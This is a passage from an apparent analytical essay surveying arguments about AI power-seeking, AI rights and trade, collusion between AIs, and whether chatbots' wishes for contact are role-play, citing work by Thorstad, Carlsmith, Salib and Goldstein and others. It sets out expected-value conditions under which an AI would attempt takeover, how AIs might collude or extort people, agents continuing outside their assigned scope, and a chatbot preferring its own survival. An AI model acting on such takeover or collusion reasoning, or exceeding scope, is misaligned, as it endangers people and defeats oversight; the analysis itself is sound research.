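Thorstad thinks this worry was reasonable for systems that receive their goals as simple formulas, but that language models are different. He relies on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's point about these models' moral understanding. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can tell that someone who wants a quick cure does not want universal cancer. Tarsney reports that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that agents built on language models are easier to align reliably than agents built by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions earn rewards.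 The contrast is less sharp for today's agents, because developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning.

Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that it would aim to save lives and avoid unnecessary harm.

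GPT-4o is now an old model, and Thorstad describes it as far from the best. Newer models probably understand such cases at least as well, so its age doesn't weaken his claim about understanding. The larger problem is that he asked the model what it would do without observing how it acted. He also described the harmful plan himself, so the model didn't have to notice the harm in a plan of its own. And as Thorstad acknowledges elsewhere in the paper, a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to tell us. Such a system could have given the same answer, though there is no sign that GPT-4o was hiding anything.

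The main reply to the argument is that an agent can understand a rule without caring about it. A con artist, for example, needs to understand honesty very well. An agent that understands what people object to may be better at avoiding harm or at concealing it. According to the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence does not determine which it will do.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation. He grants that someone could argue that superintelligent agents would understand why disempowering humanity is wrong and still not be motivated to refrain, but he insists that this claim needs an argument. Showing that AI systems are morally imperfect would not be enough, because people are morally imperfect too.

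Some evidence suggests that current agents do not always act on what they understand. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents recognised that they were acting outside their assigned scope but carried on. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on an agent's understanding to keep it within its limits. It is much weaker evidence that they would carry on if they expected their actions to disempower humanity, just as knowingly breaking the speed limit is weak evidence that a driver would run someone over to save time.

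Thorstad's 2024 paper also discusses what he calls the wise fool problem. Many arguments for catastrophe describe an agent clever enough to defeat humanity with few initial resources and against active opposition, yet too simple to grasp the reasons not to. This is a good objection to Russell's example if the system has misunderstood its instructions, but it does not apply if the system understands them and cares about something else.

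Thorstad distinguishes what training rewards from what a system learns to pursue to explain why simple training need not produce a simple mind. A system rewarded for producing humanlike text may develop complex ways of reasoning to do so. This makes crude goals less likely, but it also means that developers can't infer a system's goals from the rewards they gave it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same distinction when they argue that training will produce goals nobody chose.

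### Reasons to do one thing rather than another

Another objection is that the usefulness of resources may not even give most agents a reason to pursue them on a dangerous scale. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what "promotes" means. A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this doesn't specify what the action is being compared with.

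It can't always be doing nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who will get the job by doing nothing but will lose it by following up on the application. Doing nothing clearly promotes the applicant's goal, yet it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin's solution is to compare each action with a specific alternative. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if:

P(goal achieved, given A) > P(goal achieved, given B)

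Some reasons that sound alarming may be harmless. For example, almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than poison. He therefore has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but this should worry us only if those are likely to be his only options.

Sharadin thinks something similar is true of an AI that could acquire extreme amounts of resources. For almost any goal, the AI has a reason to acquire them rather than nothing, but it will rarely face that choice. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts would be more dangerous, and many goals don't provide one. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum can buy it just as surely with one dollar as with a million.

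The same method works for contact. An agent may have a reason to contact another system secretly if the alternative is failing at its task, but no reason if the alternative is asking its user for help. Sharadin remarks that a guaranteed basic income would keep agents from having to choose between extreme resources and none. An approved way to ask for help would similarly keep them from having to choose between forbidden contact and failure. It would not solve the problem when people want the agent to work alone, as in a test of its abilities, because the agent may then still face that choice.

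Open-ended goals are the hardest case for Sharadin's argument, because an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi could always use more computing power. He replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. He also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He would be happy to have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones, and the attempt can fail in more damaging ways.

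Neither reply is decisive. The share of all possible goals that are open-ended matters less than the share of agents people build that have such goals, and companies have obvious reasons to want agents that keep increasing profits or making discoveries. How hard it is to pursue resources also depends on the agent. A more capable one may find it easy, or may get other systems to do the work. Even an agent that only wants to buy gum might be slightly more likely to succeed with spare money, in case the price has gone up.

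Sharadin suspects that such reasons, where they exist, are usually extremely weak. An agent acts on a weak reason only if nothing else matters more to it, so what it does again depends on whether it has other values that oppose the action.

Sharadin also considers a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. Counting another grain of sand brings the world closer to one in which someone has counted them all, but acquiring a fortune does not. On this account, most agents would have no reason to gather extreme resources, but they would also have no reason to gather ordinary tools, which is hard to believe. The account's defenders usually combine it with one based on probability, and in that case Sharadin's argument again depends on comparing alternatives.

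### Whether capable agents maximise expected utility

Much of the reasoning about convergence assumes that capable agents act as if they were maximising expected utility. Omohundro defended this assumption with the example of an agent that wastes resources by travelling in circles between three cities. Tarsney attributes to Yudkowsky a related argument that training would penalise such losses until the agent stopped incurring them.

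The philosopher Adam Bales has questioned whether this shows that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. Tarsney is also sceptical of the argument, although he assumes expected utility maximisation in his own proofs. One difficulty is that training can correct only the preferences that lead to losses during training. If an agent never has to travel between the three cities during training, its circular preferences cause no losses there, and training does not select against them.

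If capable agents do not maximise expected utility, the most extreme predictions are less certain. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, an agent that works partly from habit, or stops looking once it has found a good enough plan, might never consider killing an engineer. It might also never consider contacting another system, even when contact would help.

But an agent can seek contact without being a perfect maximiser, just as people look for money, information and allies without being perfect maximisers. It is enough that an agent usually notices effective ways to achieve its goals and takes them. Expected utility maximisation would not guarantee conflict either, because, as Tarsney notes, a maximiser can rank outcomes in any order. It could, for example, rank every outcome in which it deceives people below every outcome in which it does not.

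### Many agents and uncertain tests

Thorstad's third claim may also be stronger than the argument for catastrophe requires. It is about what a wide range of agents would do, but Carlsmith's premise about harmful power-seeking requires only that some of the systems in use behave badly. If people deploy a very large number of agents, even a rare failure could occur somewhere.

Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of pursuing power to a catastrophic degree, independently of the others. Among 10,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is:

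1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because many agents are copies of the same model. If all 10,000 agents would fail together or not at all, the chance of any failure remains 1 in 10,000. But a failure would then involve all of them at once, and they might help one another if they could make contact. If failures are independent, a single bad agent could cause a catastrophe only if nobody could contain it, and thousands of other agents might be willing to help people stop it.

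This reply also changes what its supporters have to show. If a few bad agents are enough to cause a catastrophe, it doesn't matter much whether most agents would pursue power. The argument then depends less on instrumental convergence and more on how often training produces severe misalignment and whether people can detect it in time. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is invented, and none of these philosophers offers a measured one.

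Tarsney argues that if agents tend by default to pursue something, it is hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency. The agent's intelligence does not guarantee that training has worked, and its makers may not know whether they have aligned it until the agent has a real opportunity to act. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

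Tarsney also considers an agent with a basic dislike of seeking power, like Thorstad's dislike of robbing banks. If we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, he suggests, we should think it just as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. Such preferences would make its behaviour harder to predict without making power-seeking unlikely overall. Thorstad would deny that we are so ignorant, since developers choose how to train their systems and try to make them averse to harming people. Tarsney does not claim that real agents will have anything like random goals.

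Tarsney's point about confidence is strong if the default tendency is catastrophic. It is weaker if agents tend by default to seek only some power or contact, because an agent that kept this tendency might break minor rules and go no further. Thorstad's distinction between Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit therefore still matters, even if no test before deployment can be conclusive. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the argument for catastrophe, partly because it is unclear whether undesirable tendencies will be hard to remove.

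If developers discover that an agent has made forbidden contact, they can usually shut it down, retrain it or close the channel it used. But they can do none of these things once an agent has disempowered humanity, so they would need to be much more confident that an agent is safe before deploying one capable of this.

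## The case that an AI would trade rather than fight

Even an agent with entirely selfish goals might find that lawful trade serves it best. Barnett (2024) defends this view in *Consider granting AIs freedom* by imagining an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to produce as many paperclips as possible. If it steals or commits fraud, people may catch it and switch it off, ending its paperclip production. If the law lets it own property and sell its work, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly.

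Current law gives an AI no way to trade on its own behalf. A company owns its AI systems, keeps whatever they earn and can delete or retrain them when it likes. A misaligned agent that wanted to make a deal with an outsider would have to act without permission, and it would have reason to hide its goals from the company. Barnett thinks legal rights would give the agent less reason to do either. With those rights, it would still seek contact with people, but much of that contact would be ordinary business.

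### Why both sides might attack first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to explain why the current legal position could be dangerous. They consider moderately powerful misaligned AIs, which have some chance of escaping human control but would risk destruction in an open conflict.

In this model, people and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. An attack by people includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. An AI attacks by trying to stop people from pursuing their goals. Both sides have reason to make the result permanent, because a defeated opponent might otherwise recover.

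| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

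The numbers are invented, and the dilemma arises only if a surprise attack is worth more than peace. If war would destroy most of what the AI wants, the figure of 5,000 is too high, and peace might hold without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help a little, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that AIs would trust it. People would gain only peace from honouring the right, and could withdraw it as soon as they felt strong enough to win.

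### How small contracts could help

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to fight, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use however it likes.

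In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to both sides. A surprise attack is still worth 5,000, but it ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than an attack would have gained. Two sides that expect to keep trading long enough therefore do better by not attacking.

How long the two sides expect to trade matters more than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the attack. Trade can be worth more than the attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. The same calculation applies if each trade has a small chance of being the last, for instance because the company might replace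 the AI. An AI that expects to be gone in a few months may have little reason to protect a long trading relationship, unless it cares about what happens afterwards.

Even patient traders may fight, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking than by waiting. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting AIs rights would help with this too, by showing them that people intend to cooperate.

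Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This evidence supports the idea that trade encourages peace, but it comes from groups that had similar abilities and could not easily have done without one another. Trade has also failed to prevent some wars. European powers traded heavily with one another before the First World War, which Salib and Goldstein say fear of a rising rival may have caused.

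### Whether people would have anything to sell

Trade can prevent conflict only while people have something AIs want. At first this would include computers, land and power stations, but AIs could eventually buy those. After that, people would mainly have their labour to offer, and AIs might be better at every kind of work.

Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. She should still hire the accountant, because half an hour away from her clients would cost her $500. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, so that it could use its computing power to look for primes.

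The case for trade holds only if the AI is short of something people do not need. People can live without computer chips, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people. But people need energy to live, and an AI short of energy could do the maintenance itself with less energy than they would consume. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would do best to take over the power supply and let people starve.

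Comparative advantage means that some trade would benefit both people and an AI, as long as both are there to trade. It doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on, or that the AI would gain more from their work than from using their land and energy for something else.

### What an AI would weigh before seeking power

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) gives a more general way to think about these choices. He concentrates on attempts to take over the world, but he means the framework to cover milder acts too, such as escaping to outside computers or supporting another AI's bid for power. To seek power, an AI must be able to make and carry out plans, its plans must include ones for gaining power, and it must care about results far enough in the future. An AI that only cares about delivering coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover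 that would need a month.

For an AI that meets these conditions, the choice depends on five things:

- how good its best peaceful alternative is (*B*);
- how much it values what it would have after a successful takeover (*A*);
- how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing (*I*);
- how likely it is to succeed (*q*);
- how bad it would find a failed attempt (*F*).

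Carlsmith assumes that the AI roughly compares expected values. One simple way to put his five factors together is to say that it attempts a takeover when:

*q* × (*A* − *I*) − (1 − *q*) × *F* > *B*

Carlsmith uses the framework to show that the classic argument for catastrophe, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, relies heavily on one premise, that some AIs will be able to take over the world very easily and by many methods. If takeover is easy, *q* is close to 1 and the AI can ignore the consequences of failure. Even a slight preference for having more power may then be enough to motivate a takeover. If there are many methods, the AI can also look for one it doesn't object to. For example, an AI with a strong aversion to lying might find a way to mislead people that it doesn't count as a lie.

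Without that premise, the details of an AI's goals matter much more. In another version of Bostrom's paperclip example, an AI that has made a single paperclip takes over the world to keep checking its work. Carlsmith points out that this plan would be much less attractive if it had even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed. The condition of the world after a takeover matters too. Someone might want to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but not if they could only take it by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

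Carlsmith still finds the situation extremely frightening if AIs become so powerful, and he expects that many people who dismiss the danger doubt that they will. But he thinks the incentives of weaker AIs also matter, because those systems could help people prepare for stronger ones. He admits that his 2021 report paid too little attention to these incentives.

### A certain share or a gamble

Suppose an AI can get 0.3 of all resources by trading, or attempt a takeover that gives it everything with probability *q* and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that it has no objection to the methods a takeover requires and no special fear of failure. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the takeover attempt is worth *q* and trade is worth 0.3, so it attacks when *q* is greater than 0.3.

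Most people do not value money in this way, since a second million is worth less to them than the first, and an AI might be similar. If it values resources at the square root of their amount, a share of 0.3 is worth √0.3, or about 0.55, while having everything is still worth 1. This AI attacks only when *q* is greater than about 0.55. The table shows how the two thresholds change with the share that trade provides.

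| Share from trade | Attacks above this chance of success (value in proportion to resources) | Attacks above this chance of success (value is the square root of resources) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

An AI that expects people to shut it down is in the top row of the table, where any chance of success is worth taking. Giving it rights moves it down the table, but only to the extent that it trusts people to honor them. If people promise it a share of 0.3 and there is an even chance that they will take it all back, the thresholds fall by half, to 0.15 and 0.27. In this case, reliable courts would therefore raise the thresholds as much as a much larger promise would. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay expects misaligned AIs to see almost no value in their peaceful options, partly because people could not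 credibly commit to sharing the future with them.

Scruples and fear of failure also raise the threshold. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, and *I* is 0.2 and *F* is 0.5, it attacks only if *q* is above about 0.62, up from 0.3. But if *q* rises to 1, fear of failure no longer matters, and scruples reduce the value of a takeover only to 0.8, still well above 0.3.

As an AI becomes more capable, *q* is likely to rise. If the AI's share stays at 0.3, it will eventually do better by attacking. But a more capable AI can also demand a larger share, and people have reason to agree. Barnett relies here on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that wars between rational opponents result from failures of bargaining and not just from conflicting aims. War destroys things the two sides could have divided. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of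 all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than 40%.

The same calculation gives a worrying result when the sides are unequal. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning, it can expect 72% of what is at stake from fighting, and people can expect 8%. A peaceful bargain is still possible, but people would have to accept less than 28%. If the AI were certain to win and war destroyed nothing, it would have no reason to leave them anything. So a bargain could prevent violence and still leave people with little say over their future.

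AIs might also gain that much power without breaking any law. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay imagines AIs inventing an ideology so persuasive that people willingly go hungry to support a growing robot economy. A third commenter, who argues that AIs would usually do better by trading than by violence, concedes that this argument does not apply if people hand over control voluntarily.

### Trading now and attacking later

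An AI could trade now and fight later. If *q* is 0.2 today but the AI expects it to reach 0.8 in ten years, it could trade for ten years, use the profits to become more powerful, and then attack. People who foresaw this might attack first, while they could still win.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could increase the danger in this way. They would forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, copy themselves freely, or invest in weapons and political influence. An AI with property would have something to lose, so courts could fine it for breaking these rules, whereas an AI that already expected to be deleted could ignore the rules.

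These penalties work only if people notice the offence. In a comment on Barnett's essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that whatever the law prohibits, a selfish agent that would gain by breaking it will look for a way to do so secretly. He imagines an AI that would expect to double its wealth if the people it works with fell ill and died. It can release a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught. If being caught means losing everything, an AI that values wealth in proportion to its amount would release the pandemic, since 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 is more than the 1 it already has. An AI that values the square root of its wealth would not, since 0.6 × √2 is about 0.85, which is less than 1.

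Bargaining does little to solve this problem. The AI could offer not to release the pandemic if people doubled its wealth, but that would be extortion, and it or another AI could make the same threat minutes later. Byrnes thinks people seldom look for such schemes because nearly all badly want to fit into their culture, and he sees no reason to expect the same of AIs.

Barnett replies that people can design the law so that the vast majority of misaligned agents have no good reason to harm people. He accepts that it would not restrain some possible agents, such as one that wanted to steal for the sake of stealing. This may be good enough for theft and fraud, as it is among people. It is much less reassuring for pandemics, because one agent that expects to escape detection could cause enormous harm. Barnett thinks people should also keep some direct controls on AIs rather than rely on rights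 alone.

### Whether AIs would side with one another

An AI that could not defeat people alone might do so with allies, so contact with other AIs could be dangerous even if each was fairly weak. But it isn't obvious that AIs would see one another as natural allies. If their goals can vary as freely as the orthogonality thesis implies, an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants prime numbers may have no more in common with each other than either has with us. Each would want the resources the other was using.

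Carlsmith notes that an AI that needs help from others with different values can expect less for itself after a takeover. Suppose two AIs each get 30% of all resources from trade and value resources in proportion to their amount. Alone, each has a 25% chance of taking over, so neither tries. Together they have a 70% chance and would divide everything equally, so each has an expected share of 35%, which is slightly better than trading. But if they would fight over the winnings and destroy a fifth of them, the expected share drops to 28%, and trading is better for both.

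Copies of one AI might avoid that fight because they have the same goal. If both just want more paperclips to exist, it doesn't matter which of them controls the factories. Together they get 0.6 of all resources from trade and can expect 0.7 from a takeover, with nothing lost in a later dispute. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies with identical goals might be best understood as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. However, two copies are still rivals if each cares only about its own score or survival.

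AIs with different goals could all want to avoid being shut down, and so might want people to lose the power to delete them, just as workers in different trades might all want a law against unfair dismissal. But workers may negotiate or strike without wanting to overthrow anyone. An AI may also benefit when people shut down a competitor, and people could weaken an alliance by offering some of its members security. Researchers have begun to test whether models will protect one another.

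AIs might also be able to bargain with one another more reliably than people can. Bostrom suggests that an agent could prove to its partners that it will keep its word. Such a proof would make secret alliances much safer for their members. It would also make agreements with people safer, unless only other AIs could check it. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its internal numbers, so this is mainly a concern about future systems.

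Byrnes expects selfish, highly competent AIs to coordinate at our expense, because all of them could gain by agreeing to wipe out humanity and divide what people own. But the strongest AIs could later do the same to the weakest, so an AI that might one day be among the weakest has some reason to defend a general rule against taking property. Still, every AI can easily tell AIs from people, and they might trust one another to take only from people. The commenter who favours trade expects any future war to have AIs and people on both sides, because many AIs would lose if another group won. Carlsmith is more hopeful that people can prevent any one AI from becoming able to take over alone than that they can prevent AIs with different values from becoming able to do so together.

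The researcher Eric Drexler has argued that people can make such collusion difficult by using AI systems that differ in their training, knowledge and goals, giving them limited tasks, and having some of them look for faults in the work of others. A plot then needs the cooperation of many systems, and any one of them might expose it. If ten systems would each join with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all ten join is about 35% if they decide independently, but 90% if they are copies of one model that always decide alike. People could also reward a system for reporting a plot. In the example with two AIs, joining is worth 0.35 to each, so a reliable reward that raised an informer's share to 0.4 would be enough to make it report the other.

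Restricting contact between AI systems would make a plot harder to organise, but it would also restrict trade. AIs that could freely hire one another and do business would have many ordinary reasons to exchange messages, and people would find it harder to tell which messages were part of a plot.

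## The case that a chatbot's wish for contact is learned from human text

A chatbot may write that it longs to meet others like itself because it learned to write by imitating human text, which is full of characters who long for company. On this view, the model is continuing a familiar story or playing a part, and it may have no lasting desire for contact. This matters because people can bargain with an AI only if it wants something.

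*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) sets out the theory behind this view. It explains that models learn from a great deal of dialogue in which characters say "I", and that nearly all of these characters are human, with hopes and fears. A model that continues such dialogue will write as though it had them too. One of the paper's examples is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which told a user it would probably choose its own survival over his. The paper discusses love and survival rather than loneliness, but the same explanation works for all three.

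### How a model learns the part

In its basic training, a language model learns to estimate how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far:

P(next word | all the words before it)

The program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the text describes the last robot on an abandoned station switching on a radio, the robot calls out for others in the likely continuations, because that is what usually happens in such stories.

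Developers then turn the model into a chatbot by placing a hidden description of a helpful assistant before the conversation, and they usually train the model further to keep to that character. Shanahan and colleagues compare the chatbot to an improvising actor because its character is not fully fixed in advance. Many characters fit the opening of a conversation, and each new message makes some more likely and others less likely.

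Suppose the conversation so far fits a plain assistant with a probability of 98% and a lonely machine with a probability of 2%. A user then writes, "You must feel so alone." If a line like this appears in 30% of conversations with lonely machines but only 0.3% of conversations with plain assistants, the probability of the lonely machine rises to:

(0.02 × 0.3) ÷ (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.003) ≈ 67%

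A second, equally telling remark would raise it above 99%. These figures are invented, and a model does not carry out this calculation explicitly, but they illustrate how a user could unintentionally lead the model to play a lonely character with just a sentence or two.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show that a chatbot need not have anything definite in mind. The chatbot claims to have thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. We could test a wish for contact in the same way. A character that says it misses other copies of itself in one version of a reply might say it misses its makers, or no one, in the next. A consistent answer would be harder to interpret, because the model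 might just have learned to play the character consistently.

This account fits some models better than others. Shanahan and colleagues focus on models that have had only basic training, and they think it is unclear how well the account holds after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning does not always suppress an unwanted role. They cite experiments by Perez and colleagues in which some forms of it made models express a desire for self-preservation more often. Today's agents are also trained extensively to complete tasks. If contacting another system earned an agent rewards during that training, the agent may have learned to do it from the rewards, regardless of the stories in its training text.

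### Conversations between two copies

In May 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described an experiment that produced some of the warmest exchanges between AI systems. It connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji and stretches of silence. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to drift into, and says it did not intentionally train for it.

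Anthropic counted words in 200 conversations between two copies of a chatbot, rather than relying on a few chosen transcripts. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average. But Anthropic's researchers had connected the copies, so the experiment can't show that either copy would have sought contact on its own.

A simple feedback loop, like the one between a microphone and a nearby loudspeaker, could produce this drift without either copy aiming at bliss. Each copy's reply becomes the other's prompt. If Claude tends to answer a warm message with one that is 10% warmer, the tone will be about twice as warm after 7 replies and 17 times as warm after 30. A person would probably change the subject, but the second copy has the same habit as the first.

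When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, the copies ended it after about 7 turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual phase. If they had a strong desire for company, we might expect them to stay longer, although an AI could also want a short meeting.

The opening prompt cannot fully explain the blissful state, because Claude also reached it within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. This suggests that the tendency is part of the character that training produced. But the tendency is not a search for contact, because Claude already had someone to talk to in these tests.

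Models from other companies can drift in the same way. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted conversations into six phases. Models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all reached the last two phases, which are spiritual or symbolic, within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four models, so the judge was not entirely independent. Not every model becomes more emotional. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the score for a neutral tone fell from 0.57 to 0.46 between the early and late parts of long conversations for Claude Haiku, but rose from 0.71 to 0.86 for Nvidia's Nemotron. These companies train their models on much of the same human writing, so the difference probably comes from what each company does afterwards.

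*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) presents a result that is harder for the role-play view to explain. Researchers prompted single GPT, Claude and Gemini models to keep attending to their own processing. Models from all three families began to report experiences, and newer and larger models did so more strongly. Their descriptions were also more alike across the families than those produced by comparison prompts. Shared training text could explain some of this, since people who write about meditation tend to use similar language. But the models also learned from shared text about the comparison topics, so a defender of the role-play view would have to show that writing about inner attention is unusually uniform. Even if the reports were accurate, they would not show whether the models wanted contact, because each model was working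 alone.

### Personas that spread from user to user

In 2025, some chatbots began to reach other chatbots through their users. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes personas, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that claimed to have awakened and became the main subject of their users' online lives. Users posted manifestos on behalf of these personas and copied messages between them so that two chatbots could converse. They also shared "seeds" (prompts that call up similar personas) and "spores" (files that let a particular persona reappear elsewhere). The chatbot itself often seemed to suggest moving to another company's model.

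Lopez found these cases by searching by hand through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. This method can show that a pattern exists but not how common it is, because people whose chatbots never said such things had no reason to post. Lopez saw only a few complete transcripts, and many of those began with a seed, so the user had supplied the theme. The few seeds Lopez tried on a newer model produced the right sort of persona about half the time.

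A persona can spread this way without wanting to. Suppose that 10% of the people who encounter one version post its seed, and that each post leads five more people to try it. Every 100 users then produce 50 new ones, and the persona dies out. A second version includes the line "Others are waiting to wake", which persuades 30% of its users to post. Every 100 users now produce 150 new ones, and if the version starts with 100 users, the tenth round alone brings in more than 5,700. The second version spreads because it contains a sentence that leads more people to copy it, not because it has a better plan. We later find the versions that people copied.

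Lopez thinks that most of the spread probably happened without intent, but takes seriously the possibility that the personas were acting deliberately. People with very different interests posted about the same things, especially spirals, and some were upset that others had apparently copied their ideas. Lopez thinks this suggests that the chatbots were steering the conversations. But nearly all of these people had been talking to the same model, which would give them similar ideas whether or not it was pursuing a goal.

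One commenter objects that Lopez's account leaves out what the users believed. People who think they have found a new kind of mind in distress will understandably try to help it. The commenter compares the account to a description of Christians that treats the Bible as a text that infects people and never mentions that they believe it. Another commenter replies that a persona can spread equally well whether its claims are true or false. They can both be right, since something has to produce the 30% in the example, and users' beliefs are a likely cause. One prediction that *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, draws from the comparison with parasites is that successful personas will make claims that move people to act, so a persona's pleas for contact are weak evidence that it wants contact.

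### Moltbook

Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, let chatbots exchange messages without a person carrying them, so it seemed to offer better evidence. Agents there discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion based on crustaceans and posted manifestos against humanity. But the posts that became famous are a poor sample because people shared them for being startling. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

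Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how much of the activity people had prompted. The software behind the agents wakes them on a schedule, usually every four hours or more, so an agent that nobody interferes with should post at fairly regular intervals. For each account, Li calculated:

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Li scored accounts by how irregularly they posted, so an account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as influenced by people. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous group, 54.8% in the human-influenced group and the rest in between. Li could not trace any of six widely shared themes, including consciousness, the crustacean religion and hostility to humans, to a clearly autonomous account.

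These percentages are rough. Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against, and had to leave out the 82% of accounts with fewer than five posts. An agent might also post irregularly because it only sometimes found something to discuss. The main check on the method was a shutdown of the site, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. But Li says in one place that human-influenced accounts returned first and in another that the scheduled agents did.

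Other evidence points to human involvement. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found activity peaking during business hours in North America and Europe. Moltbook's instructions also encouraged agents to "start a discussion about AI/agent life", so an agent that posted about its inner life with no person involved might have been following that suggestion. Li's term "autonomous" means only that nobody seems to have triggered an agent's posts, and such an agent may not want anything from the others.

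If the agents wanted contact with one another, they did little to maintain it. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. Nearly 94% of comments were direct replies to a post, so few conversations developed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) likewise found that agents barely adapted to one another. The site's design may partly explain this, since an agent that wakes every few hours might miss a reply it would have answered. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the agents were thinly imitating human online behaviour or are social in ways that look quite different from ours.

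### A role with real effects

A chatbot that is only playing a part can still do harm. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user who sends real money to a swindler gains nothing from learning that the swindler was a chatbot in character. An agent with access to email or a bank account can do what its character would do. Brach and colleagues found agents on Moltbook, a public site, posting passwords and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets where anyone could use them.

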